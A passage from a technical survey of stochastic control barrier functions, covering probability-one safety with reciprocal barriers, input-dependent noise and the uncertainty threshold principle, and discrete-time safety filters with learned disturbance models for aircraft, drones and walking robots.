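Theorem 2 survives because a reciprocal function reacts to the noise. So and colleagues prove it with local times, but when $h$ has an upper bound there is a shorter argument, and it uses the certificates of the earlier sections. In that case $\mathcal{L}B \le \alpha(h) \le c$ for some constant $c$. Count every state with $B \ge n$ as unsafe. Then $B/n$ is a stochastic barrier certificate with initial level $B(x_0)/n$ and allowance $c/n$ per time unit, so

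$$\Pr[B \text{ reaches } n \text{ before time } T] \le \frac{B(x_0) + cT}{n}.$$

The state must pass every level $n$ to reach the boundary, so for every $T$ the probability of reaching it before $T$ is zero.

To turn this into a condition on $h$, write $m = \mathcal{L}h$ for the drift of $h$ and $r = |G^{\mathsf T}\nabla h|^2$ for its variance rate, the variance that $h$ gains per time unit. For $B = 1/h$, the generator is

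$$\mathcal{L}(1/h) = -\frac{m}{h^2} + \frac{r}{h^3}.$$

Requiring this to be at most $\alpha(h)$ gives the corrected condition of So and colleagues,

$$m \ge \frac{r}{h} - h^2\alpha(h).$$

The drift of $h$ now has to offset the variance rate divided by the distance to the boundary. For the Brownian counterexample, the condition becomes $0 \ge 1/h - h^2\alpha(h)$, which correctly fails near $h = 0$.

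Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed the same conflict independently, with a similar example. They ask only for $\mathcal{L}B \le \lambda B$ with some constant $\lambda > 0$, which for $B = 1/h$ becomes

$$m \ge \frac{r}{h} - \lambda h.$$

The probability is still one, since $e^{-\lambda t}B$ is a supermartingale and the argument with the levels $n$ still holds. Near the boundary this condition is a little easier to meet, because $\lambda h$ shrinks more slowly than $h^2\alpha(h)$. The guarantee also holds for any other noise that contributes no more to $\mathcal{L}B$. With one state variable and a linear $h$, the function $1/h$ is convex, so any weaker noise meets this requirement. An engineer can then use a fixed worst-case law.

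### How hard the controller has to push

With noise of constant strength, $r/h$ grows without limit near the boundary, and so must the control input. Some authors had concluded that unbounded control is what makes reciprocal functions safe. So and colleagues show that this isn't enough and that the rate of growth decides. Suppose that the ratio of drift to variance rate is

$$\frac{m}{r} = \frac{\gamma}{h^p}.$$

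$h$ never reaches zero if $p = 1$ and $\gamma \ge 1/2$, or if $p > 1$ and $\gamma > 0$. If $p < 1$ and the diffusion is bounded below, $h$ reaches zero with positive probability.

The proof uses the scale function

$$S(x) = \int_c^x \exp\left(-2\int_c^y \frac{m(z)}{r(z)}\,dz\right)dy,$$

where $c$ is any fixed starting point. Its generator is zero, so $S(h)$ neither rises nor falls on average. From a start at $x$, the probability of reaching $a$ before $b$ is therefore

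$$\frac{S(b)-S(x)}{S(b)-S(a)}.$$

If $S(a)$ goes to minus infinity as $a$ goes to zero, this probability goes to zero as well, and the boundary is out of reach. For $p = 1$, the integrand is $(c/y)^{2\gamma}$, which has infinite area near zero exactly when $2\gamma \ge 1$. For $p<1$, the area is finite. (In the letter's appendix, the printed formula divides the drift by the diffusion instead of by its square, but the calculations that follow use the square, so the result stands.)

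A drift away from the boundary that grows too slowly as $h$ approaches 0 does not guarantee safety with probability one, even if it is unbounded. For example, with $r = 1$ and $m = h^{-1/2}$, the state reaches the boundary with probability 0.09 when it starts at $h = 1$ and 0.64 when it starts at $h = 0.1$.

The lemma's claim that $h$ stays above some positive level forever in all the safe cases is too strong. For $\gamma = 1/2$ with $p = 1$, and for every $p > 1$, its proof shows that $h$ comes arbitrarily close to zero without touching it.

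The lemma also shows that $1/h$ requires twice the necessary drift, since its condition amounts to $\gamma = 1$ near the boundary. The function $-\log h$ requires less. Applying the generator to it gives $-m/h + r/(2h^2)$, which is at most $\lambda$ when $m \ge r/(2h) - \lambda h$. The argument with the levels $n$ then applies again if $h$ is scaled to be at most 1.

Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025), in *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*, derive a push of the same rate differently. They assume that the noise never vanishes and condition the uncontrolled process on staying in a bounded set. Conditioning adds a drift $GG^{\mathsf T}\nabla \log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the uncontrolled process stays in the set until the deadline. Near a smooth boundary, $q$ is proportional to the distance from the boundary, which gives $p = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$. For unlimited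 time, a fixed function of the state replaces $q$. For Brownian motion on an interval of length $\ell$, this function is $\sin(\pi x/\ell)$ and the added drift is $(\pi/\ell)\cot(\pi x/\ell)$. Nishimura and Hoshino's controller for an interval produces the same drift.

Wang, Teter and colleagues also claim that their test is necessary, meaning that no controller can keep the state in the set if the input matrix can't produce this particular drift. That is too strong, because half the drift on the interval also works, since $\gamma$ is then $1/2$ at both ends. The claim also fails on a disc of radius 1 where a steady drift of $(1,0)$ and standard noise act on the state, and the controller can only push towards or away from the centre. The drift they require includes $(-1,0)$, which this controller can't produce, but an inward push of $|x|/(1-|x|)$ keeps the state in the disc with probability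 one.

### Noise that fades at the boundary

The required drift depends on $r/h$, and $r$ can shrink near the boundary when the noise is state-dependent. If the diffusion of $h$ is $c\,h^q$, then $r = c^2h^{2q}$ and the smallest sufficient drift is about $\tfrac12 c^2 h^{2q-1}$. As $h \to 0$, this drift grows without bound for constant noise ($q=0$), stays at $c^2/2$ for $q=1/2$, and goes to zero for noise proportional to $h$ ($q=1$).

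Clark's original theorem is true when the noise is proportional to $h$. Nishimura and Hoshino's condition then becomes $m \ge (c^2-\lambda)h$, which is $m \ge -h$ when $\lambda = c^2+1$. This is why the lemma needs a diffusion bounded below when $p<1$. With proportional noise and $m=0$, the scale function is finite at zero, but $h$ does not reach zero in finite time.

Wang, Teter and colleagues recall an older result that leads to the same conclusion. For smooth coefficients, a set is invariant with probability one exactly when it is invariant for a deterministic system that has the Stratonovich drift and replaces the noise with an extra input $v$. This input acts through the diffusion matrix and can be arbitrarily large. A bounded controller can't counteract an unlimited $v$, so the noise must have no component across the boundary, though it can have one along it.

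All of this holds in continuous time, but in discrete time, unbounded noise can make $h$ negative even when the noise is proportional to $h$. Under the loop $h' = (0.9+0.3w)h$ with $w$ standard normal, a positive $h$ becomes negative whenever $w < -3$, which has probability 0.00135 at each step. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) instead bounds the exit probability over a finite horizon, citing the difficulty of guaranteeing invariance with probability one.

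### Stall and overspeed

Physical noise tends to vanish at natural limits, which usually differ from the safety limits. In the heated room of the first section, random changes in the heat exchange with the outside have no effect when the room is as cold as the outside air, and heater fluctuations have no effect when the room is as hot as the heater. In population models, noise proportional to the population vanishes at zero.

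The aircraft's gust noise is proportional to its speed, so it is zero at a standstill but nonzero at both the lower limit of 12 m/s, where the aircraft might stall, and the upper limit of 28 m/s. In continuous time, a standard deviation of $0.04v$ per half-second step corresponds to a variance rate of $0.0032v^2$. The table shows the smallest net acceleration away from each limit that the lemma requires.

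| Distance from the limit | Near 12 m/s | Near 28 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.27 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| 0.1 m/s | 2.3 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² |
| 0.01 m/s | 23 m/s² | 125 m/s² |

With the engine off, drag slows this aircraft by 15.7 m/s² at 28 m/s. That is too little to guarantee that it stays below the upper speed limit once its speed is within 0.08 m/s of that limit. In this model, therefore, no controller can guarantee with probability one that the aircraft stays within either speed limit, although the stall limit requires only about a fifth as much acceleration to keep the speed from crossing it.

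The model treats gusts as white noise and leaves out the squared gust, and for the upper limit those simplifications change the answer. Under the original drag law, the speed after one step is $v + \Delta t\,[u - k(v+w)^2]$. The square is never negative, so no gust can add speed beyond what the thrust provides. With half-second steps, the rule $u \le 2(28-v)$ keeps the next speed at or below 28 m/s whatever the gust. The thrust stays bounded, and the rule starts to restrict the controller only at about 23 m/s. A tail gust can at most cancel the drag, but the linear term $2kvw$ has no such limit. (The rule holds in level flight, because in a dive gravity adds speed. The drag law itself fails when the tailwind is faster than the aircraft, which at 28 m/s takes a gust of 14 standard deviations.)

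The stall limit has no such protection, since a headwind gust can slow the aircraft by any amount. If the engine can provide at most 12 m/s², then when the aircraft is flying at 12 m/s, a gust above 12.5 m/s pushes its speed below the limit within one step. Such a gust is 6.2 standard deviations from the mean, with a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The probability of staying above the stall limit is therefore less than one, but the shortfall is smaller than any plausible error in the Gaussian model of the wind.

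When the safety limit is on position, gusts change the velocity, so the distance to a wall has no noise of its own. The input can't change that distance directly either, so Clark's construction for such cases uses a barrier that combines the distance with its rate of change. Noise enters this barrier through the rate.

### Settling for less than one

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, argue that certainty costs too much. Their example is $dx = (x+u)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$ with the safe set $x<1$ and $h = 1-x$. Without noise, a reciprocal function with $\alpha(h) = h$ requires $u \le h^3 - x$, which stays bounded near the limit. With noise it requires

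$$u \le h^3 - x - \frac{\sigma^2}{h},$$

which goes to minus infinity. A real motor can't deliver that, so near the boundary the controller may have no admissible input left, and the guarantee is lost where it matters most. Nishimura and Hoshino add that a reciprocal function gives no instructions outside the safe set, where a modelling or measurement error can easily put the state.

Wang, Meng and colleagues therefore accept a lower probability. Let $c$ be the largest value of $h$ on the safe set. If $\mathcal{L}h \ge 0$ at every safe state, they show that the state stays safe forever with probability at least $h(x_0)/c$. If only $\mathcal{L}h \ge -kh$ holds, the probability of staying safe until time $T$ is at least

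$$\frac{h(x_0)}{c}\,e^{-kT}.$$

(They print $c$ instead of $k$ in the exponent, but their argument gives $k$.) Clark's condition is the case $k = 1$, so it does prove a bound, though one that shrinks with time.

The bound for all time applies less often than it seems, because it relies on the condition $\mathcal{L}h \ge 0$, which makes $c-h$ a supermartingale. Kushner's result rules out this condition on a bounded safe set where the noise never vanishes.

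The finite-time bound has no such restriction. For the aircraft near 20 m/s with a controller that reacts continuously, $h = 1 - e^2/64$, where $e$ is the speed error, satisfies the condition with $k = 0.0202$, and the ten-second bound is 0.817. The discrete-time certificate with the extra factor gave nearly the same bound, 0.816, because $1-h$ is the quadratic certificate.

Nishimura and Hoshino propose a bound for a controller whose push is at most $U$, under noise of constant strength $c$. They claim that if the controller pushes inwards with full strength wherever $h \le \mu$, a state that starts outside this strip stays safe forever with probability at least $1 - e^{-2U\mu/c^2}$. In their first example, the safe states are those above 1, and the values $U = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.0099$ give a bound of 0.862.

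This claim is false over an infinite time horizon. The proof stops the process as soon as it leaves the strip on either side, so the bound covers only one visit. In the example, a nominal input drives the state towards the limit, and the corrected controller holds it at a distance of about 0.1. The state keeps returning to the strip and risks leaving the safe set on each visit. It eventually leaves with probability one, after about 40 time units on average if it starts near the limit. In the second example, an interval with weaker noise, the certified probability of staying safe is 0.865 and the true probability is again zero, though the exit takes more than 100 million time units on average. The exponential bound is correct when the controller pushes inwards with strength $U$ at every distance $h$ from the limit, because $e^{-2Uh/c^2}$ is then a supermartingale on the whole safe set. A state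 that starts at distance $h_0$ then leaves with probability at most $e^{-2Uh_0/c^2}$.

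## Noise that scales with the control input

A stronger push $U$ always lowers the risk in that last bound, because the noise strength $c$ stays the same however hard the controller pushes. In many actuators, though, the noise grows with the input. The fluctuating heater of the first section adds noise in proportion to its setting, and a motor whose thrust varies by a few per cent adds more noise at full power than at idle. A controller that pushes harder then also disturbs the system more, and beyond some point pushing harder raises the risk.

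### The best gain and its limit

Take a loop with one state,

$$x' = ax + u\,(1+\sigma w),$$

where $w$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Without control the state grows by a factor $a$ per step, and every command reaches the system with a random relative error of standard deviation $\sigma$. For any input $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}[x'^2 \mid x] = (ax+u)^2 + \sigma^2u^2.$$

The second term is the noise that the controller creates, and it has the same form as a penalty on control effort with weight $\sigma^2$. Setting the derivative in $u$ to zero gives

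$$u = -\frac{a}{1+\sigma^2}\,x, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x'^2 \mid x] = \frac{a^2\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,x^2 .$$

For $a = 1.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the best gain is 0.96, which reduces the second moment to 0.288 of its value in one step. A gain of 1.2 makes the expected next state zero but reduces the second moment only to 0.36 of its value. The smaller gain is better because raising it from 0.96 to 1.2 adds more to the noise variance than it removes from the squared mean.

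For $a = 2.5$, the smallest growth factor is 1.25, so no controller can make $x^2$ fall on average. This holds for linear controllers, neural networks and controllers with memory, because the calculation minimises over every possible $u$ at a given $x$. On the safe set $|x| < R$, the certificate $x^2/R^2$ therefore needs an allowance of at least 0.25 per step, and its lower bound on the safety probability reaches zero by the fourth step.

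The limit goes back to Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, who used a scalar example to show that an optimal controller for unlimited time doesn't exist once the uncertainty in the system's parameters exceeds a threshold. One can see the mechanism in the loop above. Charge $x^2 + ru^2$ at each step, with $r > 0$, and let $Kx^2$ be the least expected cost over the steps that remain. Adding one more step changes $K$ to

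$$1 + a^2K\,\frac{r+\sigma^2K}{r+(1+\sigma^2)K}.$$

For large $K$, each step multiplies $K$ by about $a^2\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. If this multiplier is below 1, $K$ settles at a finite value; otherwise the cost grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. The threshold is therefore $a^2 = 1 + 1/\sigma^2$, or $a \approx 2.24$ for $\sigma = 0.5$. If $a$ also has an independent random error of standard deviation $\tau$, the multiplier increases by $\tau^2$ and the threshold drops.

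Noise in the sensor leads to the same threshold, because a gain applied to a noisy reading produces a noisy input. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) studies a controller that reads the state multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and gives a strategy that stabilises the system when $\tfrac12\log(1+1/\sigma^2) > \log|a|$.

*Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle* (Ku and Athans, 1977) extended the analysis to a multivariable problem. Using several actuators can raise the threshold. If $n$ identical motors with independent errors share a command equally, the variance of the total error falls to $\sigma^2/n$, and the threshold becomes $a^2 = 1+n/\sigma^2$. For four motors with $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives $a \approx 4.12$. The threshold does not rise if the error comes from a sagging battery that weakens all four motors together.

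### What the threshold does not rule out

The threshold applies to $x^2$. As an earlier section showed, a smaller power of the distance can fall on average where the square rises, and the same is true here. The table uses Gaussian $w$ with $\sigma = 0.5$. Its last two columns use the gain $a/(1+\sigma^2)$, which minimizes the expected next value of $x^2$.

| $a$ | Growth of $x^2$, gain $a$ | Growth of $x^2$, best gain | Growth of $\lvert x\rvert$, same gain |
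|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.288 | 0.43 |
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.90 |

At $a = 2.5$, the certificate $|x|/10$ proves that a loop starting at 1 has probability at most 0.1 of ever reaching 10, although no controller has a quadratic certificate. Raising $|x|/10$ to the power 1.44, which is close to the critical exponent for this gain, lowers the bound to about 0.036. For $\sigma = 0.5$, some power of $|x|$ falls on average under a suitable gain as long as $a$ is below about 4.2. Above that, $\log|x|$ rises on average whatever the input, so no power of $|x|$ can serve as a certificate.

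So an engineer whose system lies past the quadratic threshold should try a neural certificate before giving up on the controller.

### Training with the noise and without it

Under input-dependent noise, the loss for training a controller and a certificate together has to include the effect of the command on the noise. For the quadratic certificate, the derivative of the expected next value with respect to $u$ is proportional to

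$$(ax+u) + \sigma^2u .$$

If the learner fixes the noise level, it loses the second term, and its controller tends towards $u = -ax$. If it instead averages over $f(x,\pi(x),w)$ and differentiates through $f$, it keeps both terms. The reach-avoid method of Žikelić and colleagues has this general form, but its tests all used additive noise, so they don't show whether the learner finds the weaker gain.

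A controller trained under additive noise may fail certification when the noise scales with the control input, because training with fixed added noise of any size favours $u = -ax$, which minimises the mean square of the next state. In the table, where $a = 2.1$, this gain of 2.1 makes the mean of $x^2$ grow by 10 per cent per step, while a gain of 1.68 shrinks it by 12 per cent. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the same contrast between full cancellation and a smaller gain occurs for every $a$ between 2 and 2.24. A search for a quadratic certificate with no allowance then fails for the trained controller but would succeed for one with a slightly smaller gain. A penalty on control effort during training helps, even if the engineer added it to save fuel, because it has the same form as the noise term.

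The smaller gain also makes verification easier, because loose bounds on the network's command then add less to the worst-case mean square. Suppose that $a = 1.2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, and that bound propagation gives a range extending 0.1 on either side of the true command. At the best gain, the largest mean square in that range is 0.30, compared with 0.288 at the true command. At the cancelling gain it is 0.43, compared with 0.36. The derivative of the mean square with respect to $u$ is zero at the best gain, so a small error in $u$ has only a second-order effect there.

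Designing for random input errors also protects against constant ones. *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) proves that if a linear system's second moment shrinks to zero under multiplicative noise, the system without noise stays stable for a range of fixed parameter errors, and it gives a formula for that range. For $a = 1.2$ and the gain 0.96, the formula guarantees stability if the actuator is permanently up to 60 per cent weaker or 71 per cent stronger than the model assumes. The actual limits, calculated directly, are 79 and 129 per cent, so the guarantee is conservative. It covers only stability, and a stable loop can still cross a safety limit on its way to the target.

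### Safety filters in discrete time

The safety filters of the previous section, which replace a network's command with the nearest admissible one, work in continuous time. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, treat the discrete-time loop $x' = F(x,u) + d$ with random disturbance $d$. The safe states are those with $h(x) \ge 0$, and $h$ never exceeds a number $M$. The filter should enforce

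$$\mathbb{E}[h(F(x,u)+d) \mid x] \ge \alpha\,h(x)$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Then the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is at most

$$1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K .$$

Setting $B = 1 - h/M$ turns this into the earlier certificate with the extra factor from Santoyo and colleagues, where the initial level is $1-h(x_0)/M$ and the allowance is $1-\alpha$.

A filter has only milliseconds to find a command, and the expectation is often hard to compute. It is much easier to evaluate $h$ at the mean of the next state. If $h$ is concave, as $1-x^2$ is, Jensen's inequality says that this value is too high. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues bound the excess. If the largest curvature of $h$ in any direction is $\lambda$, then

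$$\mathbb{E}[h(x')] \ge h(\mathbb{E}[x']) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\operatorname{cov}(x')).$$

The filter therefore solves

$$\min_u\;\|u-u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(F(x,u)+\mathbb{E}[d]) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\operatorname{cov}(d)) \ge \alpha\,h(x),$$

where $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command. With $h$ concave and $F$ linear in $u$, the admissible commands form a convex set, and a solver finds the nearest one reliably.

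In their most realistic test, a simulated four-legged robot walks seven metres along a path one metre wide. They estimated the mean and covariance of $d$ from 15 minutes of walking. In 50 trials per controller, the filter with the margin produced fewer and smaller violations than the same filter without it, and the unfiltered controller did worst. The theorem assumes that $d$ has the same distribution at every step and the engineer knows it exactly. For the robot, $d$ also includes the difference between a simple model and the full dynamics, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the test.

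### When the margin depends on the command

If the covariance depends on $u$, the margin is no longer a constant that the filter can compute before it starts optimising. For the one-state loop and $h = 1-x^2$, the margin is $\sigma^2u^2$, which is exact here, and the condition becomes

$$(ax+u)^2 + \sigma^2u^2 \le 1-\alpha\,(1-x^2).$$

With $a = 1.2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and the state at 0.9, the admissible commands run from $-1.55$ to $-0.17$, compared with $-1.99$ to $-0.17$ without the noise term. The noise rules out the strongest pushes but hardly changes the weakest admissible one. If a network overcorrects with $u = -1.8$, the filter has to weaken the command, even though that command pushes the state towards the middle of the safe set.

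A fixed worst-case covariance is a poor substitute for one that depends on the input. If the actuator allows commands up to 2 in size, the largest noise variance is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. Using this variance for every command leaves no admissible input at $x = 0.9$, because it assigns even the smallest command the noise of the largest.

The threshold also affects whether the filter has an admissible command. At $a = 2.5$ with $\alpha = 0.9$, one exists only for $|x|$ up to 0.53. A filter that ignored the input noise would still choose a command beyond that range. At the edge of the safe set, it could choose a command that cancels the state exactly and predict $h = 1$, the highest possible value, when the true expected value is $-0.56$.

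If each noise component is linear in $u$, the trace is a sum of squares of linear functions and hence convex, so the admissible set is still convex. The constraint is now quadratic in $u$, and second-order cone solvers (fast solvers for convex problems of this type) can handle it. Other kinds of dependence can break convexity. For instance, if the noise variance levels off at high thrust, the admissible set may split into separate pieces. A solver may then return a command that isn't the nearest admissible one, or fail to find an admissible command at all. Any command that meets the condition still has the theorem's safety guarantee, but performance and reliability may suffer.

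### Learning the disturbance from flights

Engineers often have no formula for the covariance. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023) learn it from flight data in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*. For each recorded step, they take the difference between the observed next state and the one their model predicts. They then use these differences to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random samples resembling its training data, given the drone's state. The network draws a hidden random variable and turns it into a Gaussian distribution over disturbances. Averaging many of these Gaussians gives a mean and a covariance for the current state, which the filter uses in the condition above.

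In simulation, the disturbance variance was 51 times as large at ground level as at high altitude. In 100 trials per controller, the learned filter, trained on 20 two-second flights, behaved much like one given the true moments. It was less conservative than a filter with one constant covariance and more robust than filters with no covariance margin.

A human pilot first flew a real quadrotor for about two minutes of training flights. Its onboard computer then ran the network at 100 Hz and the optimisation at 300 Hz. In the first test, the researchers dropped the drone from about two metres at least 50 times for each method and let the filter stop the fall. The standard filter, which assumes the model is accurate, became unsafe almost immediately. The learned filter did about as well as a simpler network that predicts only the mean, because the disturbance varied little between drops.

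The drone then carried a 0.55 kg cable-suspended load that its model did not include. The filter with the mean-only network violated the safety condition, and the filter with the learned covariance did not. The published averages cover 14 flights. Even if none of 14 flights failed, the failure probability could still be as high as 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The theorem is of little help with that number. In the simulations $\alpha$ was 0.9975 and the filter ran 333 times per second, so after two seconds $\alpha^K$ is 0.19. The theorem therefore allows a failure probability of 0.81 even for a drone that starts in the safest possible state. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues say the bound is loose partly because it doesn't account for the covariance being small during most of the flight.

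The bound also holds only for the true mean and covariance, and the filter uses learned ones. One can calculate what an error costs with the general theorem in the earlier paper, which allows the expected value of $h$ to fall short of $\alpha h(x)$ by some amount $\varepsilon$. This adds

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha^K}{1-\alpha}$$

to the bound on the failure probability. For the two-second simulation the second factor is about 324, so a shortfall of only 0.1 per cent of $M$ per step adds 0.32. Nobody supplied a proven limit on $\varepsilon$ for the learned network. In the flights the guarantee is therefore a reason to design the filter in this way, and the evidence for safety is the flights themselves.

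The swinging load breaks another of the theorem's assumptions because its pull persists from step to step, as gusts do. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues explain that the disturbance looks random because the drone's state doesn't include the load's position. The theorem would apply only if the load's motion were added to the state, which would require another sensor.

Their model also makes the disturbance depend on the state but not on the command. This keeps the margin constant during the optimisation, but it causes a problem when noise scales with the input. The network learns the average disturbance for the commands the pilot gave in each state, and the filter matters most when it overrides those commands. If the pilot used half thrust near the ground and the filter commands full thrust to stop a fall, noise proportional to thrust has four times the variance the network learned. To learn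 this effect, the network would need the command as an input, and training flights would have to vary the command in every state.

The proof that the filter always has an admissible command also allows thrusts that real rotors can't produce. It divides the required thrust by the cosine of the tilt angle, so the thrust grows without limit as the drone tips onto its side and becomes negative when it is upside down.

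### Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation

The trace margin corrects an average and doesn't make the filter more conservative when the outcome is uncertain. The margin is zero when $h$ is linear, however large the noise. Two 2026 papers instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation.

Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, consider a controller that sees the state only through noisy measurements. Their filter requires

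$$\mathbb{E}[h(x')] - \beta\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[h(x')]} \ge \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)],$$

where all averages are conditional on the measurements so far and $\beta$ is here a caution factor, not the per-step allowance. Both the mean and the variance may depend on the command. If $h$ is linear and the noise is proportional to $u$, the standard deviation is the length of a vector that is linear in $u$, so the problem stays convex.

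Input-dependent noise limits how cautious such a filter can be. Suppose a push of size $u$ raises the mean of $h$ by $u$ and adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma u$. The left side of the condition then increases by at most $u(1-\beta\sigma)$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta \ge 2$, pushing harder never helps meet the condition, so the filter may have no admissible command near the limit.

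Lin and Egerstedt prove a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. The bound doesn't depend on $\beta$, because the proof uses only that the subtracted term is nonnegative and then drops it. The extra margin is therefore a heuristic that doesn't improve the proven bound.

The heuristic greatly reduced collisions in their simulations of a vehicle navigating dense obstacles, with 500 trials per setting. In the setting they call accurate, 99.0 per cent of runs with the margin were free of collisions, against 69.0 per cent for the plain expectation condition. In the setting they call inaccurate, the figures were 95.6 and 62.2 per cent. A third filter, which bounds the chance of a bad step, avoided collisions in 95.8 and 75.8 per cent of runs in the two settings, but at most 12.6 per cent of its runs reached the goal in time. The linear model in these tests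 has additive noise, so the standard deviation doesn't depend on the command.

The bound doesn't extend easily to noise that scales with the control input. It needs limits on the random changes in the estimated $h$, set in advance for every step, and these limits would have to cover the strongest command the filter might issue. The changes must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's. With Gaussian noise and a quadratic $h$, they aren't sub-Gaussian, because the square of a normal variable has heavier tails.

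Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, apply a similar margin to walking robots in continuous time. They subtract $\kappa\sigma_h(x)$ from the drift condition of a control barrier function, where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the direction in which $h$ changes. The covariance is the sum of two learned parts. The first estimates uncertainty about the dynamics from the disagreement among several learned models, and the second is a network's prediction of the randomness of sensors and terrain. Neither part depends on the command within a step, so the constraint stays linear in $u$ and the filter runs at 200 Hz. They report three to ten times fewer safety violations than with other controllers.

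They also state that the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, but the condition in that proposition contains $\kappa$ and no $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't determine how large $\kappa$ must be. The statement is false if there is no time limit. Let $dx = u\,dt + dW$ and $h = x$, so that $\sigma_h = 1$. The command $u = 2-x$ meets the condition with $\kappa = 2$ and a coefficient of 1 on $h$. The state then fluctuates around 2 and reaches zero, the boundary of the safe set, with probability 1. This takes about 57 time units on average if it starts at 2. A constant margin gives only a bounded push at the boundary, and the previous section showed that this is too little when the noise doesn't vanish there.

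Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to single phases of ground contact, which are short, and describe the guarantee as practical rather than a complete proof. A finite-time bound like those in the previous section could cover such a phase if the covariance were correct. Their filter also has a slack variable, which lets it violate the constraint with a large penalty when no command satisfies it. This keeps the robot moving, but the safety condition doesn't hold at those moments.
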